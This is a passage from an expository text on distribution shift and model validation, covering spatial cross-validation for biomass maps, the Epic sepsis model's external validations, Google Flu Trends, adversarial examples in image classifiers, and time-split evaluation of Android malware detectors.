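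### The dispute over holding out whole regions

Ploton and colleagues concluded that every large-scale mapping study should use spatial validation. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argue that holding out whole regions tests the model only in places far from its training data, while the finished map also includes many places close to a plot. Holding out regions can also remove entire environments from the training data, so the model extrapolates more in the test than on the map.

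To check this, they treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 by 1,642 kilometres, as the truth. They drew 500 squares, trained a random forest on them, and compared each method's estimate of the error with the actual error over the whole area. They did this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the squares were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error.

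Both sides can be right, depending on how much of the map is near a sampled plot. Suppose a map's average error is 50 tonnes per hectare near the plots and 80 far from them. Random cross-validation on clustered plots would give about 50, and holding out regions would give about 80. If 90% of the map is near a plot, its average error is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53, which is close to the random score. If only 20% is near a plot, the average is 74, which is closer to the regional score. In either case, someone who wants to use the model in a new country needs the error far from the plots, which is why benchmarks such as WILDS hold out whole countries.

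Wadoux and colleagues propose a probability sample, in which every square on the map has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for measurement. The average error on a simple random sample of squares is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error. Test squares that lie next to training plots don't bias this estimate, because on average the sample includes them in the same proportion as the map does.

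A probability sample requires access. If crews can't enter a war zone or a flooded forest, those areas have no chance of selection, and the estimate covers only the rest of the map. Crews also can't sample next century's forest. When a probability sample isn't available, Wadoux and colleagues allow that ordinary cross-validation may still be useful, and Linnenbrink and colleagues report that several later studies cited them to justify random folds. That reading is risky because field data often come from wherever crews happened to work, and Wadoux and colleagues found random folds too optimistic for clustered data.

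### Masking unfamiliar places

Even a well-estimated average error doesn't show where on the map the model is likely to fail. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) propose marking the "area of applicability", the part of the map where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the cross-validation score to hold on average.

They first put all the predictors on a common scale and multiply each by its importance to the model. If shuffling the rainfall values greatly increases the model's error, for example, differences in rainfall count for a lot. They then find the training point most similar to a new place k and compute a dissimilarity index:

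DI(k) = minᵢ d(k, i) / d̄,

where d(k, i) is the distance between place k and training point i in the weighted predictors, and d̄ is the average distance between training points. A place with exactly the same predictor values as some training point has an index of zero, even if it is on another continent.

The threshold comes from cross-validation. Each training point also gets an index, based on its distance to the most similar point in a different fold. The threshold is the highest of these indices after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the quartiles are 0.20 and 0.36, the threshold can't exceed 0.36 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.60, so a mountain square with an index of 0.75 would be blank on the published map.

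Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. In one of them, with 50 training points and an outcome between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The actual error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside it. Disagreement among the random forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of the actual errors.

Another example used 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds gave an error of 0.019, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.036. Random folds also gave a much lower threshold, because each point had a very similar point in another fold, so the area of applicability shrank to places very similar to the training points. The true error was 0.022 inside that area and 0.046 inside the larger area obtained by holding out clusters. The random-fold error was therefore roughly right for a small part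 of the map, but it would have been a mistake to apply it to the whole map.

The index depends on the single most similar training point, so one isolated plot can bring a whole type of terrain inside the boundary. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that also counts how many training points lie within the threshold. A high index doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

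### Matching the test to the map

Another approach is to choose folds that make the test about as difficult as the map. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this with geographical distances. Their method, k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching (kNNDM), compares two curves. G_map(r) is the share of map locations that have a training plot within distance r. G_test(r) is the share of held-out plots that have a plot from another fold within distance r. The mismatch is the area between the curves:

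W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr.

If every held-out plot is 5 kilometres from its nearest training plot and every map location is 60 kilometres from its nearest training plot, W is 55 kilometres and the test is much too easy. The algorithm tries several groupings of the plots, from a few large clusters to many small ones, merges the clusters in each grouping into folds, and keeps the split with the smallest W. If the plots aren't clustered relative to the map, it uses random folds.

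In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, kNNDM gave reasonably accurate error estimates for all five sampling patterns. On a biomass map of Europe, it underestimated the error when the plots were strongly clustered. W explained at least 60% of the variation in the estimates' accuracy in the Iberian simulations but only 28% in the European ones, so distance only partly explains why a place is hard to predict.

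In a 2026 preprint, Linnenbrink and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by treating interpolation between plots and extrapolation to a new region as two ends of a continuum. They repeated the Amazon experiment with four sampling patterns: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a region separate from the one they mapped. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for the first three. For the separate region, even kNNDM and spatial blocks were too optimistic, although the estimates improved when they counted only predictions inside the area of applicability. If the new region is far enough away, no split can put the test plots as far from the training plots as the region is.

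They recommend methods that adapt the evaluation to the mapped area. Some, such as kNNDM, choose the folds to match it, and others weight the test results. *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a post on Nowosad's blog Thinking in spatial patterns, explains that an unweighted average can mislead because some conditions are more common on the map than in the test data, as in the example of day and night photographs. But the preprint agrees with Wadoux and colleagues on the main point: only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate, and every form of cross-validation is a substitute.

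### Forests that look the same from above

Suppose two forests have the same climate and look identical in satellite images, but the trees in one have denser wood. The sampled forest holds 300 tonnes per hectare and the unsampled one 400. A model trained on the sampled forest will predict 300 for both. The unsampled forest has a dissimilarity index of zero, so it lies inside the area of applicability. kNNDM can't detect this concept shift either, because it uses only the locations of the plots and the map squares.

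Holding out regions can reveal such differences among the sampled regions. If wood density varies between Ploton and colleagues' 44 clusters in ways the predictors miss, for example, that variation contributes to the error of 77.5 tonnes. But using that figure for an unsampled region assumes it is no more unusual than the sampled ones. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that mapping beyond the training locations assumes the learned relationships still hold there.

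The simulations are poorly suited to testing this assumption. Meyer and Pebesma simulated the outcome as a fixed function of climate variables across all of Europe. The Amazon experiments took their "truth" from one of the large-scale biomass maps that Ploton and colleagues had questioned, which was itself made from satellite and environmental data. The relation between predictors and biomass is therefore probably more uniform on that map than in the real forest, which would make all the methods look better at long range than they are.

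A few measurements in the second forest would expose the problem. If the model's errors there have a standard deviation of 80 tonnes, the average error on 16 randomly placed plots has a standard error of 80/√16 = 20 tonnes, so a bias of 100 tonnes would be obvious. In their 2020 preprint, Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the dissimilarity index to decide where to sample next. Crews who relied on the index alone would go to places unlike the training data and never visit this forest, so they should also place some of the new plots at random inside the area of applicability.

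## Records of deployed prediction systems in medicine and public health

Hospitals keep records of what happened to their patients, so researchers can check a deployed system's predictions without sending out field crews. But those records depend on which patients doctors tested, when they tested them and how they defined the disease.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis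 prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives Epic's AUC for the model as 0.76 to 0.83. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing scores 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

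Chance can't explain the drop from at least 0.76 to 0.63, since the developer's figure is based on 405,000 encounters. But the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes, while the University of Michigan team used clinical criteria and a different time of onset. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The drop therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of label.

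*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later evaluations of the same version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, who measured 0.62 overall but 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from doctors who already suspected it.

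Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The old version kept running silently, so the two could be compared on the same patients with the same labels. The new version did better at every site, but the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Finding one case that would begin within the next 12 hours took between 21 and 35 alerts.

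Those figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the developer considers the model's scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. They compared the scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, hospitals report quality of care under SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is for public health surveillance. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 2,366 under SEP-1 and 3,881 under ASE.

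| Evaluation | Version | What counted as sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | Clinical criteria | 0.63 |
| Kamran and colleagues, before treatment | 1 | Clinical criteria | 0.47 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 1 | Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Four health systems, 2026 | 2 | Sepsis-3 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2 | ASE | 0.85 |
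| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2 | Sepsis-3 | 0.89 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | 2 | SEP-1 | 0.94 |

The last three rows differ by up to nine points even though the patients and scores were the same. If a hospital compared its result under one definition with a developer's result under another, it could mistake such a difference for distribution shift, or miss a real shift of the same size.

Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The new version may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, although the restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

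### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from search counts how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same quantity from doctors' reports, but a week or two later. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept 45. On held-out weeks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's.

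Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the revised system had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, at one point by more than a factor of two. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

One explanation is that people changed how they searched. Suppose that in a city of a million people, half of those with flu search for it, along with 0.5% of everyone else. If 10,000 people are ill, there are 5,000 searches from the sick and 4,950 from the healthy. If a news story then doubles searching among the healthy, the total rises from 9,950 to 14,900. A model fitted to the old pattern would give an estimate of 20,000 people ill.

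The other explanation is that Google changed the search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. If these features prompted another 4,950 healthy people to search for flu, the model would make the same mistake. Both explanations describe a concept shift, because the same number of searches now corresponds to less flu, and the total count can't distinguish between them.

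Lazer and colleagues thought the search engine was the more likely cause of the overestimates, since a news scare in one winter could not explain two years of them. Outsiders couldn't test this inference directly because Google hadn't published its search terms. Lazer and colleagues also blamed the original method. With so many candidate terms and so few weeks of flu data, some terms would match the flu season by chance, just because they were popular in winter.

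This failure was avoidable because the correct figures arrived only slightly late. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from two-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Flu Trends, and that combining the two was better still. A system that corrected itself after each CDC report, much as adaptive conformal inference adjusts its prediction sets, would not have repeated the same error for two years.

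### Relations that depend on local practice

In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) explain in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* that the hospital tended to send asthmatics straight to intensive care. The original study was meant to help decide which patients to admit, before they had received any intensive care.

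Suppose, using made-up numbers, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthmatics who get ordinary treatment and 5% of asthmatics in intensive care. If all asthmatics go to intensive care, their death rate in the records is 5%, and it is about the same in held-out records from the same hospital. A doctor who relied on the model to send asthmatics home would expose them to a 20% or higher risk of death. Researchers found this danger in the data, and the case does not document harm to patients.

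Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that if the records included who went to intensive care, a model could use that information to make predictions that don't depend on the admission policy. But if every asthmatic went there, the data would contain no asthmatics who received ordinary treatment, so overlap would fail and the 20% would remain unknown. They also show that models built to ignore unstable relations can do worse on average, the same trade-off as with the cow classifier that ignores grass.

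Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) give a hypothetical example of a similar problem with antibiotics in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. A large hospital builds a model that identifies patients at risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The model works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because only the large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use.

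Diagnostic models can fail to transfer between hospitals. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, cite a 2018 study of a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. It did well on images from the hospital where researchers had trained it, but significantly worse on images from two other hospital networks. X-ray departments differ in their equipment and in the text and orientation of their images, and a model can learn to associate these features with pneumonia if one department sees sicker patients.

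### When the definition changes

Whether a patient is correctly labelled as diabetic can change while their body stays the same, because the diagnostic criteria change. *Dataset Shift*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Sontag, reproduces a chart of US diabetes rates that marks two such changes. In 1997 the threshold for fasting blood glucose fell from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre, so a person with a level of 130 met the glucose criterion for the first time. In 2010 doctors adopted haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over several weeks, as another test.

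Suppose 60 people in a group of 1,000 have glucose levels of 140 or more, and another 30 have levels from 126 to 139. A model that identified diabetes perfectly under the old threshold would miss 30 of the 90 cases under the new one. If the hospital stored the glucose readings, its analysts could relabel the old patients and retrain the model. They couldn't do the same for the 2010 change, because many of the old patients never had an A1c test.

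In 2015, American hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10). The codes don't correspond one to one, so a model that uses them as inputs loses some of those inputs at the switch. If its developers derive the labels from codes, the set of patients who count as having a disease may also change. In the lecture *Dataset Shift*, Kellis suggests translating both systems into a common vocabulary, although this can lose distinctions found in only one of them.

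Kellis also notes that shift doesn't always hurt performance. In a study of wound-care records included in the lectures, a classifier distinguished 2013 records from earlier ones with an AUC of 0.98. Like alarms about inputs, that figure doesn't measure how well a model predicts healing.

### Patients whose outcomes are missing or late

Labels are selective when someone's decision determines whose outcome becomes known. Under Sepsis-3, patients count as having sepsis in the records only if doctors ordered cultures and gave them antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the cases in their 2026 study did not include patients with sepsis who never received this treatment.

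Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors recognise and treat 80 of them. The records label the other 20 as free of sepsis. A model raises 300 alerts, which include 60 of the treated cases and 5 of the untreated ones.

| | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases the model caught | 60/80 = 75% | 65/100 = 65% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 60/300 = 20% | 65/300 ≈ 22% |

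The records make the model look better at finding cases than it is, and slightly worse at avoiding false alarms. They would also mislead a hospital choosing between models. A second model that raised the same alerts plus 15 more, one for each of the remaining untreated patients, would catch 80% of all cases. The records would still show it catching 75%, and the share of its alerts recorded as correct would fall to 19%. The hospital would therefore reject the second model, even though it found the patients its doctors had missed.

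Doctors could review the charts of a random sample of the 920 patients without a sepsis label. But a sample of 200 would contain only about four missed cases on average, too few for a precise estimate.

Late labels cause a different bias, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 10% of 1,000 new patients will die within 90 days, and 60 of those 100 deaths happen in the first month. An analyst who checks after a month and counts everyone else as a survivor will find a death rate of 6% and conclude that the model overestimates the risk. If the analyst instead keeps only the patients with a final outcome, the death rate will be 100%, since nobody has yet survived for 90 days. Waiting the full 90 days removes the bias, but the result describes patients who arrived three months ago.

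### When doctors choose to look

Doctors also decide when to test a patient. A blood test at three in the morning suggests that someone was worried, whatever the result. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of a "clinical presence shift", in which the patients and their illnesses stay the same but the timing and choice of tests change. Because the model receives only the recorded tests, both the inputs and their relation to the outcome can appear to shift.

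Researchers used records of 31,692 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Patients who arrived at weekends and survived had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. The researchers trained some models on weekday patients and others on the same number of weekend patients, then compared their results on the same test set of weekend patients.

The measure was the C-index, roughly the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to whichever of two patients dies sooner. Across seven methods, the average difference between weekday and weekend training ranged from 0.011 to 0.020, with standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.012. The difference was 0.011 both for the researchers' own method, which learns to predict the next test as well as survival, and for a simpler network that received the same timing information but wasn't trained to predict it.

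Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the timing of tests makes models less transportable, contrary to common advice, but the differences between methods are too small for their experiment to establish this. The experiment does suggest that performance dropped little when models moved from weekdays to weekends within one hospital, though this may not hold for a move to another hospital or country. Their paper also cites studies in which methods designed for distribution shift failed to improve predictions of death across hospitals or years, much as invariant methods failed to beat ordinary training in WILDS.

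### Validation where the model is used

Futoma and colleagues argue that the failure of the antibiotic model in their example at the rural hospital is no reason to stop using it at the hospital where it works. They say that requiring models to work everywhere often produces mediocre ones, because local habits carry useful information. They think hospitals should share the procedure for building, testing and monitoring a model, rather than the model itself. Each hospital would have to show that its model works on new patients over time, and update it when practices change.

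Each health system tuned the second version of the Epic model locally, and it beat the old version everywhere. Local tuning may have helped, but the improvement can't be credited to tuning alone, because the new version also used a different algorithm and dealt with known flaws in the old one, and nobody in the 2026 study tested it without local tuning.

Local validation is also harder for small hospitals. The smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study recorded 31 sepsis cases under ASE among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. If a model detected 60% of 31 cases, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Such a hospital would have to wait years for a precise result, or rely on evidence from other hospitals and assume that its patients are similar.

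Jeanselme and colleagues accept that a model may not need to work in other hospitals, but reply that it must keep working in its own as conditions change there. Even within one hospital, validation protects patients only if the test resembles the decision that doctors will make with the model. In the asthma case, local records would have confirmed that asthmatics rarely died, but only under the admission policy that the model was supposed to help replace. Futoma and colleagues cite the same case when they advise hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons.

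### Causes and failures that records can miss

Records can show that a model did worse in one place than in another without showing why. In the 2026 study of four health systems, the new Epic model did best at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92) and worst at Michigan (0.82). Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth (2.2% of encounters, against 5.9% at Michigan), and more of the cases began in the emergency department (60% against 39%). Michigan's patients also stayed longer and had more complex illnesses. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the old version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. These factors tend to occur together, so comparing a handful of hospitals can't show which ones affect the model's performance.

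Telling whether an alarm saves lives is even harder. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. But alerts and extra vigilance may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Alerts can also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which is one way predictions alter outcomes. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients died before the alerts, and 20 of 150 died afterwards because doctors had added 50 mild cases, the odds of dying would fall by 38% even though no lives were saved. A trial that switched the alerts on in randomly chosen wards and counted deaths among all patients would avoid this problem.

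Researchers have checked few of the places where these models run, so the records don't show how common such failures are. The Michigan team described its 2021 study as the first independent validation of the Epic model, about three years after the model's release. According to TechTarget, a review of outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 included 22 studies covering 34 sites. By then the second version of the sepsis model alone was running in 731 hospitals. Hospitals with research staff are probably more likely to publish an evaluation, and their patients may be unusually ill, so the models could be doing better or worse in hospitals that nobody has studied.

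## Experiments and field data from environments that react to the model

Unlike patients monitored by a sepsis alarm, people who write spam or malware change their work to get past filters, and loan applicants change their behaviour when they learn what a lender rewards. In these settings, the target distribution T depends partly on which model the developer deploys.

### A shift aimed at the model's errors

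Suppose a spam filter errs on 1% of the messages in S. A seasonal change in what people write about might raise or lower that figure somewhat, because the change is unrelated to the filter's mistakes. But a spammer who has found one kind of message that gets through can send only that kind. The filter's error rate on that spammer's messages is then 100%, although neither the filter nor the correct label of any message has changed. The messages are also no longer independent draws, because the spammer sees whether one arrives before choosing the next.

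Spelda and Stritecky distinguish this kind of pressure on a deployed model from interference with the data used to train and test it. Interference can corrupt the test score. Suppose someone gets spam labelled as harmless, and this spam makes up 5% of the messages a company collects. If the model learns to let it through, the test counts those answers as correct, so a measured error of 3% means a true error of 8%. In the worst case that Spelda and Stritecky consider, the labels no longer have any relation to the inputs, so the model can't learn anything from them.

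Independently relabelling a random sample of the collected messages would expose the false labels, but it would not help against a spammer who later changes their messages. A filter that its developers keep retraining on incoming mail is vulnerable to both problems.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Image classifiers can fail on photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they arise because classifiers use faint patterns that do predict the label. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as quirks of training.

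Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the input. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that an opponent is allowed to make:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in every dog picture and −0.1 in every cat picture, and an opponent can shift each measurement by 0.3 toward the other class. If dogs are labeled +1 and cats −1, the average product of label and measurement is 0.1 before the shift and −0.2 after it, so the texture is useful but not robust. If ear shape measures +1 in dogs and −1 in cats, the same shift reduces its average only to 0.7.

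To find out whether such patterns matter, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to a different class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

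When the new classes were chosen at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In another version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label, such as "frog" for every dog. A classifier that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call dogs frogs and got almost every test image wrong. The classifier trained on these labels still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from patterns that people can't see.

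They also tried the reverse, removing the faint patterns. They began with an adversarially trained classifier, which is trained to minimise the error after the worst allowed change instead of the ordinary error. For each training image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's internal features for it matched those for the training image. They then trained a new classifier on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they rebuilt the images from an ordinary classifier's features. The table gives accuracy on the original test photographs, before and after an opponent alters them.

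| Training method | Training images | No alteration | Alteration up to 0.25 | Alteration up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from an ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt from a robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 colour values, which each range from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 0.5, if spread evenly, changes each value by less than 1% of its range.

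Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) produced some robustness on images with most of the faint patterns removed, so the weakness comes partly from the data. Nothing in ERM favors ears over textures. A held-out test doesn't reveal the problem, because the textures also predict the labels in the test data.

Spelda and Stritecky go further and say that such patterns most likely exist only in the training and test data. The experiments don't establish this, because their test photographs came from the same source as the training ones. A texture that an opponent can reverse might still be predictive when only the camera changes.

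Later work has qualified the explanation. Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. They can't explain the 43.7% accuracy in the other version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, so a new classifier can't learn the task from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of trained weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes of this kind. Removing every faint pattern from a dataset would therefore probably not prevent all adversarial attacks.

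### The opponent behind a robustness score

A threat model is a statement of what an opponent knows, wants and is able to change. It records where developers have settled between assuming no opponent and assuming one without limits, and Spelda and Stritecky point out that this choice is only as good as the developers' current knowledge of their opponents. (The regret bound for meta-induction holds even against an unlimited opponent, but every method in the pool may then do badly.)

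The last row of the table gives one classifier's scores against three different opponents. None of the scores covers rotating a photograph by a few degrees, which usually changes the pixels by far more than 0.5 but leaves the picture easy to recognise. The scores also depend on how well the researchers searched for damaging alterations, and a better search could lower them but not raise them.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by 4.4 percentage points and raises accuracy on photographs altered by up to 0.5 by 70.9 points. It therefore raises overall accuracy if opponents alter more than about 6% of the photographs. A developer can't simply look up that percentage, because opponents are likely to turn up more often where a model is easy to fool and there is something to gain.

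A proof can replace the search for damaging alterations, but it still requires a threat model. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the opponent knows the learned model and sees each case before altering it. The learner gives each prediction a radius and guarantees that the prediction is correct if the opponent moved the case by less than that distance. Suppose past loans show that everyone with a credit score below 40 defaulted and everyone above 60 repaid, and that the correct rule is a single cut-off. If applicants can raise their scores by less than 15 points, one who arrives with a 75 started above 60, so the learner can safely predict repayment. For a score of 50 it has to abstain, because the cut-off could be on either side of 50.

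The guarantee fails if no single cut-off is correct or if an applicant can add 40 points. It is still stronger than many robustness certificates, which ensure only that small changes to the input won't change the prediction. Balcan and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same answer meets that standard.

People also have to decide what counts as an error. Suppose the true cut-off is 50, and an applicant's score goes from 48 to 52 and gets them the loan. If the applicant paid off a debt, the higher score may reflect a lower risk, and approval is correct. If the applicant only learned what to write on the form, the risk is the same as before. Balcan and colleagues define four measures of robustness, two of which count this approval as an error. Those two compare the prediction with the correct label at 48, and one of them also assumes that applicants who already deserve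 approval won't alter anything, since they have nothing to gain. Of the other two, one compares the prediction with the correct label at 52, and the other ignores any change that alters the correct label.

### Malware in order of date

Android malware provides field data from a setting with real opponents. Researchers usually label an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flag it and as harmless if none does. Papers on malware classifiers have reported F1 scores as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

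Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two well-known malware classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When tested on randomly held-out tenths of the data, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When both were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

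Malware comes in families of closely related apps. If researchers test on a random tenth of the apps and train on the rest, a test app from a family of only three has a 99% chance of having at least one relative in the training data. In actual use, the first app of a new family has none. A random split also lets the classifier train on apps newer than the ones it is tested on.

The share of malware in the test set also affects a detector's score. One version of MaMaDroid, trained mostly on malware, had an F1 score of 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. In the second case, a program that called every app malware would have scored 0.95.

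Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, followed classifiers for four years after training, using 259,230 apps. They summarised the monthly F1 scores F₁, …, F_N by the area under the curve:

AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ (F_k + F_{k+1}) / 2.

Over the full 48 months, this measure was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs. They had scored 0.85 and 0.84 in tests on random tenths of the data. Calculating the same measure over three months at a time shows how the scores declined.

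| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 10–12 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

After nine months, a company using Drebin might have concluded that its performance was stable. The later recovery would have been just as misleading, since the lowest scores came right after it.

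Newer data show similar losses. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The best classifier's F1 score was 0.97 on apps from the training years, but averaged 0.59 for 2016–2017 and 0.47 for 2018–2025, with large differences between years. The share of malware varied from year to year, which affects F1, but the percentage of malware that the classifier missed also rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%. False alarms became rarer over the same period, so someone who monitored only complaints about blocked harmless apps would have thought the classifier was improving.

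The pattern also appears in the harder task of naming an app's family, where *AndroTruth* (2025) reports much worse results on later apps than on random splits. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that combining several kinds of data about each app worked better over long time gaps than using any one kind, but performance still declined. The kinds of data also agreed with each other less as time passed.

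The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) compared two datasets that both follow the TESSERACT rules and cover 2014 to 2018. All five classifiers tested scored higher on the same dataset. That dataset counted an app as malware only if 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the other required four, and the stricter threshold may have left out harder cases. The datasets also dated apps differently. The paper then resampled the harder dataset twice, from the app archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in the training data. The measured loss can therefore depend on when researchers collect the apps.

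None of these studies shows that malware authors were responding to the classifiers tested. Malware authors do rewrite their apps to avoid detection, but Android and harmless apps also changed over the same years. The results show how quickly a malware classifier can become outdated, but not how much of the decline was due to evasion.

Retraining helps if the new labels are good. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) found that classifiers' scores tended to fall when the link between an app's features and its class weakened, and to recover when retraining worked well. But according to Pendlebury and colleagues, antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, so a developer who waits for settled labels trains on malware that is about a year old. Drebin's score dropped from 0.75 to 0.62 in its first year.

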